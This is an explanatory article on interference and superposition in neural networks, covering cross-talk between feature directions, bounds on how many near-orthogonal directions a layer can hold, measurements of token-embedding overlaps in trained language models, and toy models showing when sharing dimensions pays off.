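# Interference between shared circuits in neural networks, and how many features near-orthogonal directions can hold

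## Features, circuits and what it means for them to interfere

Interference in an artificial neural network is the unwanted effect that one feature or function has on another when they share directions, neurons or weights. Such sharing is common. A large language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT, uses the same set of weights to recognise French, complete computer code and recall the capital of Peru, and few of its neurons are used for only one of these tasks. Reusing parts lets a network do more with fewer of them, but the resulting interference makes it harder to explain the network or to change one function without affecting others.

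*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986 on concepts spread across many units. The survey covers mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Most of the vocabulary for interference comes from this field.

### Activations and directions

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights set in training, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. That function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one entry in the output list, and the values of a layer's neurons on a given input are its activations. A layer with d neurons has width d, and its activations form a vector in a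 d-dimensional activation space. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes that a language model's layers have widths in the thousands, while the model seems to represent millions of concepts.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the text is in French". The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own neuron, and training sometimes produces this. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one orientation. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and such neurons are typical in language models. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in the older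 model GPT-2, but only 5,203 of them captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity.

Researchers therefore look for features in directions rather than in single neurons. A direction assigns a fixed weight to each neuron in the layer, and a feature with value x adds x times those weights to the activations. Levine reports that in several publicly released chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and that adding or subtracting this direction turns refusal on or off.

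The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The weak form has good support, but some features lie on curves or spread over several interacting subspaces, which counts against the strong form. Even the refusal result shows only that one direction is enough to change the behaviour, and the model may represent refusal in other ways too. The arithmetic of interference assumes that features are directions, so it applies to a real network to the extent that the network's features behave like directions.

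### Cross-talk

Suppose a layer represents N features. Feature i has a direction wᵢ of length 1 and, on the current input, a value xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector is the sum of all these contributions:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N

A readout is any operation that recovers a feature's value from h. The simplest takes the inner product of h with the feature's own direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The inner product of two unit directions is their overlap, equal to the cosine of the angle between them: 0 when they are orthogonal, 1 when they coincide, −1 when they point opposite ways. Reading feature j therefore gives

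wⱼ · h = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ), where the sum runs over every feature i other than j.

The term xⱼ is the signal, and the sum is the cross-talk. Each other feature contributes its value times its overlap with feature j, so it contributes nothing if it is inactive or if its direction is orthogonal to wⱼ. Since a d-dimensional space holds only d mutually orthogonal directions, some features must overlap once N exceeds d.

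Five features in a plane make the formula concrete. Space their directions evenly, 72 degrees apart, so that they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, an arrangement that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, saw small networks reach by training. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the remaining pairs by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The readings follow, with every active feature at value 1:

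| Active features | Reads 1 | Reads 2 | Reads 3 | Reads 4 | Reads 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours each read 0.31 even though they are absent. A thresholded readout can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. Only feature 1 then stays above zero, at 0.69, which a later layer can scale back up. The same rule works when features 1 and 2 are both active, and returns exactly 1 for each. It fails when features 1 and 3 are active. Their directions partly cancel, while feature 2 lies between them and picks up interference from both, so the readout shows only feature 2, which is absent. When all five features are active,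 the vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

So the harm depends on the angles between features, the number of features active at once (k), which ones they are, and how they are read out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula with a separate readout direction for each feature, which can differ from the feature's own direction. If the plane held only features 1 and 2, one could read feature 1 along a direction at right angles to feature 2 and get its value exactly, even if the two features overlapped. This no longer works with five features, because two numbers cannot supply five independent readings.

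### Superposition without polysemantic neurons, and the reverse

Superposition is the storage of more recoverable features than there are dimensions, along overlapping directions. Recoverability matters because a plane can hold any number of overlapping directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires, in addition to overlap, that a single decoder recover each feature with at most a fraction ε of its variance unexplained.

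Whether that condition holds can depend on the type of readout. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues work out, two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single neuron whose value is x₁ − x₂. Applying a ReLU to the neuron's value recovers feature 1, and applying it to the negative of that value recovers feature 2, with an error only when both features occur together. If the features are independent and equally common, this error becomes negligible as they become rarer, but the best linear readout still leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. A researcher who tested the neuron only with a linear probe would therefore underestimate how well it represents the two features.

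Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, each has its own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees points feature 1 along (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 along (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the overlap between the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the features don't interfere, and reading along the rotated directions returns both values exactly, whatever they are and however often the features occur together.

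Intervening on neurons as if they were the natural units can create cross-talk in a representation that had none. If feature 1 is active at value 1, setting the first neuron to zero changes the vector from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), which reads as 0.5 on feature 1 and 0.5 on feature 2.

Such a rotation is harmless if the next operation is a matrix multiplication, which can undo it. The axes matter when a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and Elhage and colleagues expect this to encourage features to line up with neurons, though it does not force them to. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that must multiply two inputs, x and y. A natural method is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. The neurons then respond to both x and y, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has enough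 to represent each input separately. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish.

### Circuits and shared parts

Features describe what a network represents at one point in its computation, and circuits describe how it gets from one feature to the next. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. In InceptionV1, for instance, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. Researchers have since built circuits from larger pieces too, and "circuit" now usually means the set of components and connections that carries out one function. Depending on the level of detail chosen, a component may be a single neuron, a whole feed-forward block (a stack of layers like those described above), or an attention head, which moves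 information between positions in a text.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each attention head and feed-forward block takes its input from one running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Each component's output is therefore summed with everything that earlier components have added.

Several features can share one activation space, as in the pentagon, and several functions can share the same components or weights. A component is shared if more than one function depends on it. The standard test is ablation, which means removing the component, or replacing its output with an average, and checking which functions perform worse. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) applies this test to individual weights in a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons, trained on five related rules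 for binary sequences. It silences one weight at a time and measures the change in each rule's output. The weights can then be grouped by the rules that depend on them. For example, some weights are used only for rule 1, and others for exactly rules 1 and 3.

An inactive feature has value zero, so it adds nothing to the cross-talk, but an idle circuit can still cause interference because its weights stay in place. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a mathematical study of packing many small circuits into one network, finds that the largest errors arise when signals from the active circuits leak into the idle ones, pass through their weights, and return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer.

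Changing a shared part is also risky, because a change meant for one function can alter another. Suppose feature 1 drives function A and feature 2 drives function B, both through the neuron that holds x₁ − x₂. A outputs the ReLU of the neuron's value and B outputs the ReLU of its negative, so each gives 1 when only its own feature is present. To make A respond more strongly, an engineer adds 0.5 to the neuron's bias. With feature 1 present alone, A's output rises from 1 to 1.5. But with feature 2 present alone, the neuron's value moves from −1 to −0.5, and B's output falls by half. Ablating the neuron would remove both functions.

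If each function had its own neuron, the same change to A's neuron would have left B at 1. The network would also have handled both features at once, whereas the shared neuron outputs zero for each when both are present. But a thousand such functions need a thousand neurons if each has its own, and only five hundred if each pair shares one.

A network is modular if each function has its own parts, which can be changed without affecting the other functions. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) distinguishes modularity in neurons, where each function has its own set of neurons, from modularity in subspaces, where a linear transformation can separate the functions even though every neuron serves several. The two features rotated by 45 degrees are modular only in subspaces, so editing along their directions can change one without affecting the other, but editing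 neuron by neuron cannot. A related requirement for circuits, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls specificity, is that the circuit found for one task should differ from the circuits of unrelated tasks. Otherwise, it reveals little about how the network does that particular task.

Researchers disagree about how much sharing harms a network. One argument that it does little harm is geometric. The number of near-orthogonal directions, meaning directions whose overlaps stay below some small bound, grows exponentially with d, as Levine notes, so a wide layer has room for nearly everything. Elhage and colleagues emphasize rarity, since features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and sharing then helps more than it hurts. Another view is that the limit comes from computing with features rather than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*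 (2024) studies how few neurons and weights can compute a given set of features, and in the construction of *Circuits in Superposition 2* the number of circuits that can work grows only with the square of the width. Prieto and colleagues question whether crowding explains the overlap. When features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, training can place their directions close to each other because the interference between them helps.

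## The case that high-dimensional space has room for almost everything

The geometric argument that sharing causes little interference relies on the fact that the number of near-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with width, but how much this helps a particular layer depends on the actual number of directions available at its width.

### Counting near-orthogonal directions

The count comes from choosing directions at random. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses vectors whose d entries are each independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. Every such vector has length 1. The overlap of two of them is a sum of d terms, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d. Most of these terms cancel, so the overlap has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 12,288, the width of the largest GPT-3 model, the standard deviation is about 0.009.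 Directions drawn uniformly from the sphere behave the same way.

Overlaps many times larger than this are extremely rare. To see how rare, write the overlap as S/d, where S is a sum of d random signs. For any positive number λ, the average of e^(λS) is (cosh λ)^d, which is at most e^(dλ²/2). Whenever S reaches dε, e^(λS) reaches e^(λdε), and a positive quantity cannot reach a level more often than its average divided by that level. The chance is therefore at most e^(dλ²/2 − λdε). Setting λ = ε makes this as small as possible, and counting negative overlaps as well doubles it:

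P(|overlap| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2)

N random directions form N(N−1)/2 pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair has an overlap above ε is no larger than the sum of the chances for each pair, which is below N²·exp(−dε²/2). If N is at most exp(dε²/4), this sum is less than 1, so some draw must have no overlap above ε. There are therefore at least exp(dε²/4) directions whose pairwise overlaps all stay within ε.

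At d = 12,288, a tolerance of 0.1 guarantees about 2×10¹³ directions, more than a billion per dimension. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 divides the exponent by four and guarantees only about 2,200, fewer than the 12,288 directions of an exact orthogonal basis. The guaranteed number exceeds 12,288 only when the tolerance is above about 0.055. Saying that a real layer has room for "exponentially many" directions therefore means little without a stated tolerance.

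Random choice guarantees these figures, but the maximum is higher. Drawing more directions than necessary and then discarding one from each bad pair gives a much larger guarantee. With ½·exp(dε²/2) draws, the number of bad pairs is on average at most half the number of draws, so at least ¼·exp(dε²/2) directions remain. At a tolerance of 0.05, that is about 1.2 million directions instead of 2,200.

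### Distances, and limits on any arrangement

Discussions of superposition often credit this count to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 theorem about distances. For any N points in a space of any dimension, the lemma guarantees a linear map into d dimensions, with d of order log N/δ², that changes each squared distance between the points by at most a fraction δ.

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, derives near-orthogonality from the lemma by applying the map to N mutually orthogonal unit vectors and the origin. A vector's distance from the origin is its length, so the images have squared lengths between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The squared distance between any two of the original vectors is 2, so the squared distance between their images is between 2 − 2δ and 2 + 2δ. The inner product of two images is half the difference between the sum of their squared lengths and their squared distance,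 so its absolute value is at most 2δ. The lemma thus implies that exponentially many near-orthogonal directions exist. The direct argument gives better constants because it does not have to preserve the distances within an arbitrary set of points.

Both routes give lower bounds on the number of directions. For an upper bound, Garg and colleagues use a theorem by the combinatorialist Noga Alon. It shows that, for a tolerance ε between 1/√N and 1/2, N directions with overlaps below ε need at least on the order of log N/(ε²·log(1/ε)) dimensions. Even the best arrangement can therefore improve the exponent dε² only by a factor of order log(1/ε).

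The Welch bound sets a floor under the largest overlap. For N unit directions in d dimensions, with N larger than d, some pair must overlap by at least

√((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

Shi and colleagues give a short proof that starts by putting all the overlaps into an N×N table, with ones on the diagonal. The table's eigenvalues add up to N, and at most d of them are nonzero because the directions lie in d dimensions. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least N²/d, and this total equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting N for the diagonal leaves at least N(N − d)/d as the sum of the other N(N − 1) squared entries. The largest squared overlap between different directions is at least the average one, so it is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)).

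For a million features at d = 12,288, the floor is 0.00897, while random directions have a typical overlap of 0.00902. The best possible arrangement therefore lowers the average squared overlap by only about 1.2 percent compared with random directions. Beyond that, better packing can only remove the unusually large overlaps, and it is not obvious that training does so. Levine lists a version of this question as an open problem, namely whether penalising the average squared overlap in a small network also lowers the largest overlap. The average squared overlap, about 1/d, also appears in a proposed law for how a model's loss falls with width, which is part of the case for sharing rare features.

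### Cross-talk from many features at once

Even when every pairwise overlap is small, a reading can be inaccurate because it picks up all the active features at once. If k features are active with values of at most 1, and each overlaps the feature being read by up to ε, the cross-talk can reach kε. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 100 active features, the error can reach 10, ten times the signal. Having room for 2×10¹³ directions therefore does little to guarantee an accurate reading for such an input.

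An error that large would require all 100 overlaps to be near their limit and have the same sign. With random directions, the signs vary and the contributions mostly cancel. Each active feature of value 1 adds a variance of 1/d, so the total has a standard deviation of √(k/d), which is about 0.09 for k = 100. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that the cross-talk on any one reading exceeds t with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/2k). Rescaling the activations, as most language models do between layers, makes no difference because it multiplies the signal and the cross-talk by the same factor.

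However, all N readings have to be right at once, and the largest of a million random errors is about five standard deviations from zero, which here is about 0.44. If present features have value 1 and absent ones 0, a threshold of 0.5 will usually still separate them, but with little margin.

Small changes in k use up the remaining margin quickly, while large changes in N hardly touch it. Treating the cross-talk as normally distributed gives these figures for random directions at d = 12,288:

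| Features stored (N) | Active at once (k) | Typical cross-talk | Absent features reading above 0.5, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.09 | 0.015 |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 200 | 0.13 | 44 |
| 1 million | 300 | 0.16 | 690 |

Storing a hundred times as many features adds one or two false detections per input, while tripling the number of active features adds hundreds, so that false detections outnumber active features by more than two to one.

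This success depends on the threshold. Shi and colleagues show that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear readout leaves at least (N − d)/N of their total variance unexplained. With a million features in 12,288 dimensions, that share is 98.8 percent. Yet in the first row of the table, a threshold detects nearly everything. Both results hold because a feature that is active on one input in ten thousand has a variance of only 0.0001, while the cross-talk on its reading has a variance of 0.008. A linear readout therefore returns mostly noise around zero, which reduces the variance it explains but rarely crosses the threshold.

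### How many dimensions recovery takes

Theorists have found three rates at which the width must grow with k. The rates do not conflict, because they apply to different readouts or different requirements for which inputs must work.

The lowest proven requirement for recovery on every input comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a sparse signal from few measurements. The readout is an optimisation that picks, from all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the version of the theorem that Levine presents, this exactly recovers every input with at most k active features, provided that the encoding roughly preserves the length of every feature vector with up to 2k nonzero values. The condition uses 2k because two inputs with k active features each can differ in at most 2k places, and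 an encoding that roughly preserves the length of their difference cannot send two different inputs to the same activations. Random directions have this property with high probability once d is of order k·log(N/k).

A rate of this form makes sense because it matches the amount of information involved. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, and at a fixed precision each activation carries only a few bits. The optimisation comes close to this limit because it fits all the features together, so once one feature accounts for part of the activation vector, the others do not have to. An inner product with one direction cannot make this correction.

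The optimisation takes many steps, but a network layer computes its output in one. Garg and colleagues therefore consider a single linear readout that must recover every feature to within ε, on every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. If all overlaps stay below ε/k, then k of them add up to less than ε, so replacing ε with ε/k in the earlier count gives a sufficient width of order k²·log N/ε². This width grows with k² because the allowed overlap is proportional to 1/k, and the width needed for a given overlap grows with the inverse square of that overlap.

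Their main result is that no linear readout can do much better, because the width d must be of order at least (k²/log k)·log(N/k). For the proof, let rⱼ be the vector that the readout uses for feature j, and put the inner products rⱼ·wᵢ into an N×N table. The diagonal entries are close to 1, since each feature must read correctly when it is active alone. The table's rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. Alon's theorem implies that such a table must have high rank if all its off-diagonal entries are small. So if d is too small, every group of N/(4k+1) features contains a pair in which one changes the other's reading by more than ε/k.

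Since every group contains such a pair, Turán's theorem from graph theory gives a minimum number of pairs. That minimum is high enough that, for at least one reading, 2k or more other features each disturb it by more than ε/k. At least k of those disturbances have the same sign, so an input that activates exactly k of those same-sign features at full strength shifts the reading by more than ε.

Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds when features are either present or absent and the readout only has to land on the correct side of a threshold. Adding a bias and then applying an increasing activation function does not lower the bound either. A threshold helps with the most common inputs, as it does with the pentagon, but the bound is for readouts that must handle every input.

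Vompa drops that requirement. For a fixed set of k active features and randomly drawn directions, a width of (2k/ε²)·ln(2N/δ) is enough to keep all N readings within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, if there is no other noise. This width grows only in proportion to k. Some combinations of features still produce interference that adds up in one reading, but they are a tiny share of all combinations. Averaged over random sets of directions, only a small share of inputs therefore fail, as long as the active features are chosen independently of the directions. Vompa's simulations used widths from 64 to 512, up to 4,096 features, and 40,000 trials per setting. The observed failure rates approached those predicted by the normal approximation as failures became rare.

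The last column of this table leaves out all constants, so it shows relative sizes rather than real widths:

| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Order of the width needed | For N = 1 million, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation over all features | Every input with k active features | k·log(N/k) | 920 |
| One linear map | Every input with k active features | Nearly k²·log N | 138,000 |
| One linear map | A typical input with k active features | k·log N | 1,400 |

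The difference between the two linear cases is still large when the constants are included. In a layer of width 12,288 with a permitted error of one half, the 1.2 million directions with overlaps of at most 0.05 allow any ten features to be active, because ten times 0.05 is one half. For a typical input and a million random directions, Vompa's formula allows about 80 active features, with at most a 1 percent chance that any reading is off by more than one half.

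Geometry alone does not determine whether a trained network is nearer to 10 or to 80. The typical-input result assumes that the directions of the active features are unrelated. In real text, some features tend to occur together, and training can respond by moving their directions apart or closer together. If features that often occur together also disturb the same reading with the same sign, cross-talk grows in proportion to k rather than √k. If training separates their directions, the network can do better than it would with random ones. Vompa acknowledges that trained directions need not be uniform and describes the connection to language models as speculative.

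A network might also combine several layers into a readout that is closer to an optimising one. Some evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, wide auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active directions from a large learned list. The usual design finds these directions in one pass, with a linear map and a simple selection rule. Vompa compared it with designs that subtract what they have already explained and search the remainder.

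On activations from the image model CLIP, the single pass explained 70 percent of the variance, and an iterative design called matching pursuit explained 76 percent with 32 steps. On the language model Qwen3-4B, both explained 99.9 percent, so Vompa also replaced the real activations with the reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. It rose by 0.100 with the single pass and by 0.041 with matching pursuit. Another iterative design, run for 16 steps, did worse than the single pass, raising the loss by 0.132. Repeated correction can therefore recover information that one pass misses, but not reliably. The experiment tested an external tool, so it does not show whether the model's own layers read features this way.

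Even if every stored feature could be read out perfectly, the next layer could not use them all at once. Garg and colleagues point out that a layer computes only as many linear readings as it has neurons, and that the resources needed to compute with features require a separate argument from those needed to store them.

### Which overlaps have to be small

So far, each feature's readout has mostly pointed along the feature's own direction. In the general case, the reading of feature j is

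rⱼ · h = xⱼ(rⱼ · wⱼ) + Σ xᵢ(rⱼ · wᵢ), where the sum runs over every feature i other than j.

Accuracy requires only that rⱼ·wⱼ is close to 1 and that rⱼ·wᵢ is close to 0 for every other feature i. This formula does not include the overlap between two feature directions, wᵢ and wⱼ, or between two readouts.

Garg and colleagues show how much the direction that stores a feature can differ from the direction that reads it. They take near-orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, c_N and two more, a and b, that are nearly orthogonal to these and to each other. They store feature i along cᵢ + λa and read it along cᵢ + λb. The inner product of one feature's readout direction with another's storage direction has four terms, each small because it pairs two different near-orthogonal vectors. When both directions belong to the same feature, one of the terms is cᵢ·cᵢ = 1, so the reading is correct.

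With λ = 3 and all vectors scaled to length 1, any two features overlap by about 0.9, and each feature overlaps with its own readout by only about 0.1. A plot of the feature directions would look too crowded to read, yet one linear map reads the representation accurately.

In this arrangement, the vectors are about √10 long before scaling, so a readout also magnifies any unrelated noise in the activations by that factor. The required width in the proof grows by a factor of (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 here, although its dependence on k and N stays the same. Garg and colleagues prove that if the feature vectors and readouts all have lengths close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each readout must nearly coincide with its feature's direction and different features must be nearly orthogonal. This result depends on the lengths, so researchers would have to check them in a trained model before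 drawing conclusions from the overlaps between its features.

### Packing in trained models

Guha measured the overlaps between token embeddings in 45 openly available language models. A token is a word or part of a word, and its embedding is the vector the model first uses to represent it. For each model, Guha scaled the embeddings to length 1 and computed the overlap between every pair. The mean overlap plus two standard deviations is an estimate of how much unrelated directions can overlap in that model. The estimate is below 0.1 in 31 models and above 0.2 in the other 14.

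Guha concludes that the 14 models with high values do not keep their embeddings nearly orthogonal. This is true of the raw vectors, but it does not show that the embeddings cannot serve as distinguishable directions. The average overlap in this group is typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and a component shared by all the embeddings would produce such overlaps, as the vector a does in the construction of Garg and colleagues. A suitable readout can filter out such a component. Subtracting the average embedding before measuring the overlaps would show how much of the overlap the shared component explains.

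The paper's central claim is that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma drastically underestimates how tightly trained models pack their directions. Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096 and a measured tolerance of 0.0645. At that tolerance, the lemma gives about eight directions with the best proven constant. When Guha fitted the constant to simulated random vectors, the figure rose to 277. The model has 32,000 tokens, so Guha infers that training produced a far tighter packing than chance would.

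The figure of 277 applies to sets of directions in which no overlap exceeds 0.0645. For the token embeddings, 0.0645 is the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, and many pairs exceed it. If the overlaps were normally distributed, about 2.3 percent would, or some 12 million of the 512 million pairs. The figure therefore doesn't apply to the 32,000 embeddings. Even if it did, they would not contradict the lemma, which guarantees a minimum number of directions and sets no maximum.

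A fairer test applies Guha's measure, the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, to random vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, their overlaps have mean zero and standard deviation 1/√4,096, so the measure is 0.031 however many vectors there are. The trained embeddings in Llama 2 7B score 0.0645, about twice as high. In all 31 models with low overlap, the measured value is between 1.4 and 4.5 times the random value of 2/√d. By this measure, trained embeddings are further from orthogonal than random vectors, perhaps because related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" end up close together.

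Random overlaps shrink as width increases, which affects how to interpret Guha's finding that wider models tend to have smaller overlaps. Guha suggests that wider models may favour reliable retrieval over capacity. Relative to the random value for its width, however, the widest model in the sample is less orthogonal than the three low-overlap models of width 2,048. Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384, has an overlap 3.1 times the random value, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 times for the three narrower models.

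Guha's simulations support the idea that deliberately arranged vectors can overlap less than random ones. Guha used gradient descent to reduce the largest overlaps in sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors. The largest remaining overlap, ε, fit the formula ε ≈ √(1.293·ln(N/d)/d) with an average error of 7.9 percent. For 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives 0.025, compared with about 0.09 for random vectors and a Welch floor of 0.015. It makes sense that the formula uses N/d in place of N, because up to d vectors can avoid overlap altogether.

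Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million near-orthogonal directions, using a version of this formula with more fitted constants. The estimate is fragile because the simpler formula gives about 2 billion for the same width and tolerance, even though the two versions fit the simulations almost equally well. The simulations at this width also went no further than eight vectors per dimension, while the estimates imply thousands. Guha therefore recommends using such capacities to compare models rather than as absolute counts. The tolerance comes from token embeddings, and Guha treats its extension to features in later layers as a hypothesis to be tested by direct measurements there.

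## The case that sharing pays when features are rare

The packing bounds describe how many directions a layer could use, but not whether a network benefits from using more than d of them. Elhage and colleagues argue that it does if features are rare. They imagine a much larger network with a neuron for every feature. Most of its neurons would be at zero on any given input, because most features are rarely present. For instance, a language model may represent a minor public figure whose name appears less than once in a million tokens. A small network can simulate the large one by placing the same features along overlapping directions. Interference makes the simulation noisy, but without overlap the small network would have to leave out most of the features.

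Leaving out a feature causes an error whenever that feature occurs, whereas sharing, with a suitable readout, causes an error mainly when overlapping features occur together. If two independent features each occur with probability p, the expected error from leaving one out is proportional to p and the expected error from sharing is proportional to p². The error from sharing therefore gets smaller relative to the error from leaving a feature out as features get rarer.

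### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues calculate these errors for the neuron that holds x₁ − x₂ and its two ReLU readouts, when each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The alternative stores feature 1 exactly and always outputs 0 for feature 2.

| Features present | Probability | Neuron's value | Squared error if they share | Squared error if only feature 1 is kept |
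|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives an average error of 2p² for sharing and p for keeping one feature. Sharing therefore has the lower error when p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 for sharing, compared with 0.01 for keeping one feature.

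The comparison is slightly unfair to the alternative, which could output the average value p for the missing feature and cut its error to p(1 − p). The simple sharing readout has a lower error than that only when p is below one third. But a similar correction also improves sharing. When the neuron's value is zero, either both features are present or neither is, and the probability that both are present is q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). A ReLU with slope 1 − q and bias q outputs q in that case and stays exact in the others. With both corrections, sharing has the lower error for every p below one half.

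This gain disappears with a linear readout, which misses half of each feature's variance at any p. The total error is then p(1 − p), the same as from keeping one feature and reporting the average of the other. Elhage and colleagues note that in larger networks too, a purely linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Rarity helps only because a nonlinear readout can remove the cross-talk that a lone active feature causes on absent ones.

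### What trained toy models do

To see whether training finds such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built small networks that compress a list of synthetic features and then reconstruct it. Each of the N features is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx and then x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where W is a table with d rows and N columns. Column i is the direction wᵢ of feature i, and the network reads each feature along the same direction that stores it. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all features, where the weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance. The experimenters varied p, the importances, N and d, and also trained a version without the ReLU.

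One set of networks had 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30 percent less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the trained network gave the five most important features orthogonal directions and left out the other 15. The version without the ReLU did this at every level of rarity. With the ReLU, sharing increased as features became rarer, starting among the less important features and gradually reaching the most important ones. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions appeared first, as in the one-neuron example. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

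A smaller experiment separated the effects of rarity and importance. It gave a model one dimension for two features and varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. After training, the second feature was missing, shared the dimension with the first, or had the dimension to itself. Sharing required rare features, and the more the two differed in importance, the rarer they had to be. The best arrangement changed abruptly from one outcome to another.

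Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the main results. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the one-dimensional case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found a fourth outcome. When both features are common and important, they can point the same way, each with length about 0.71, so the network stores only a multiple of their sum. His solution also shows that some boundaries that appeared sharp are gradual.

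### Shapes and filtering

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups. The groups occupied mutually orthogonal subspaces, so a feature interfered only with members of its own group. Besides opposite pairs, the groups included triangles and pentagons in two dimensions, and tetrahedra and square antiprisms (solids with eight corners) in three. Over a wide range of feature rarity, pairs were the most common group, and the network used half a dimension per feature. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

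The shapes reflect which interference a ReLU can remove. When only one feature is active, negative interference causes no error because the ReLU sets the affected outputs to zero. In a triangle, every pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5, so Shi and colleagues show that a single active feature of any positive size is recovered exactly, even though three features share two dimensions.

A pentagon also needs a negative bias to subtract the cross-talk between neighbours. With the bias at −0.45 and all five directions stretched to length 1.20, a lone feature of value 1 still reads as 1, but a value of 0.5 reads as 0.28, and anything below 0.31 reads as 0. A smaller bias would preserve more of the weak signals but let through some cross-talk, so the trained bias has to be a compromise.

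This filtering works best when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by how many features are active and note that inputs with at most one active feature dominate when features are rare enough. Their pentagon appeared at p = 0.05, where 90 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one. But a large model with a million features, each occurring on one input in ten thousand, would have about 100 active at once.

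Whether features are rare enough to share dimensions therefore depends on how many there are. Since k is about pN, the compressed-sensing requirement of on the order of k·log(N/k) dimensions becomes pN·log(1/p). For a fixed p, the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the width. Ignoring constants, this allows about 22 features per dimension at p = 0.01 and about 1,100 at p = 0.0001. A network can use the exponential number of near-orthogonal directions only if features become rarer as their number grows.

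### Dividing a fixed number of dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the choice between storing, sharing and leaving out as a budget problem. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself and the directions can have any length. A feature orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1, and a missing feature has capacity 0. In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature has capacity 0.4. Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as the fraction of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues measured for each feature.

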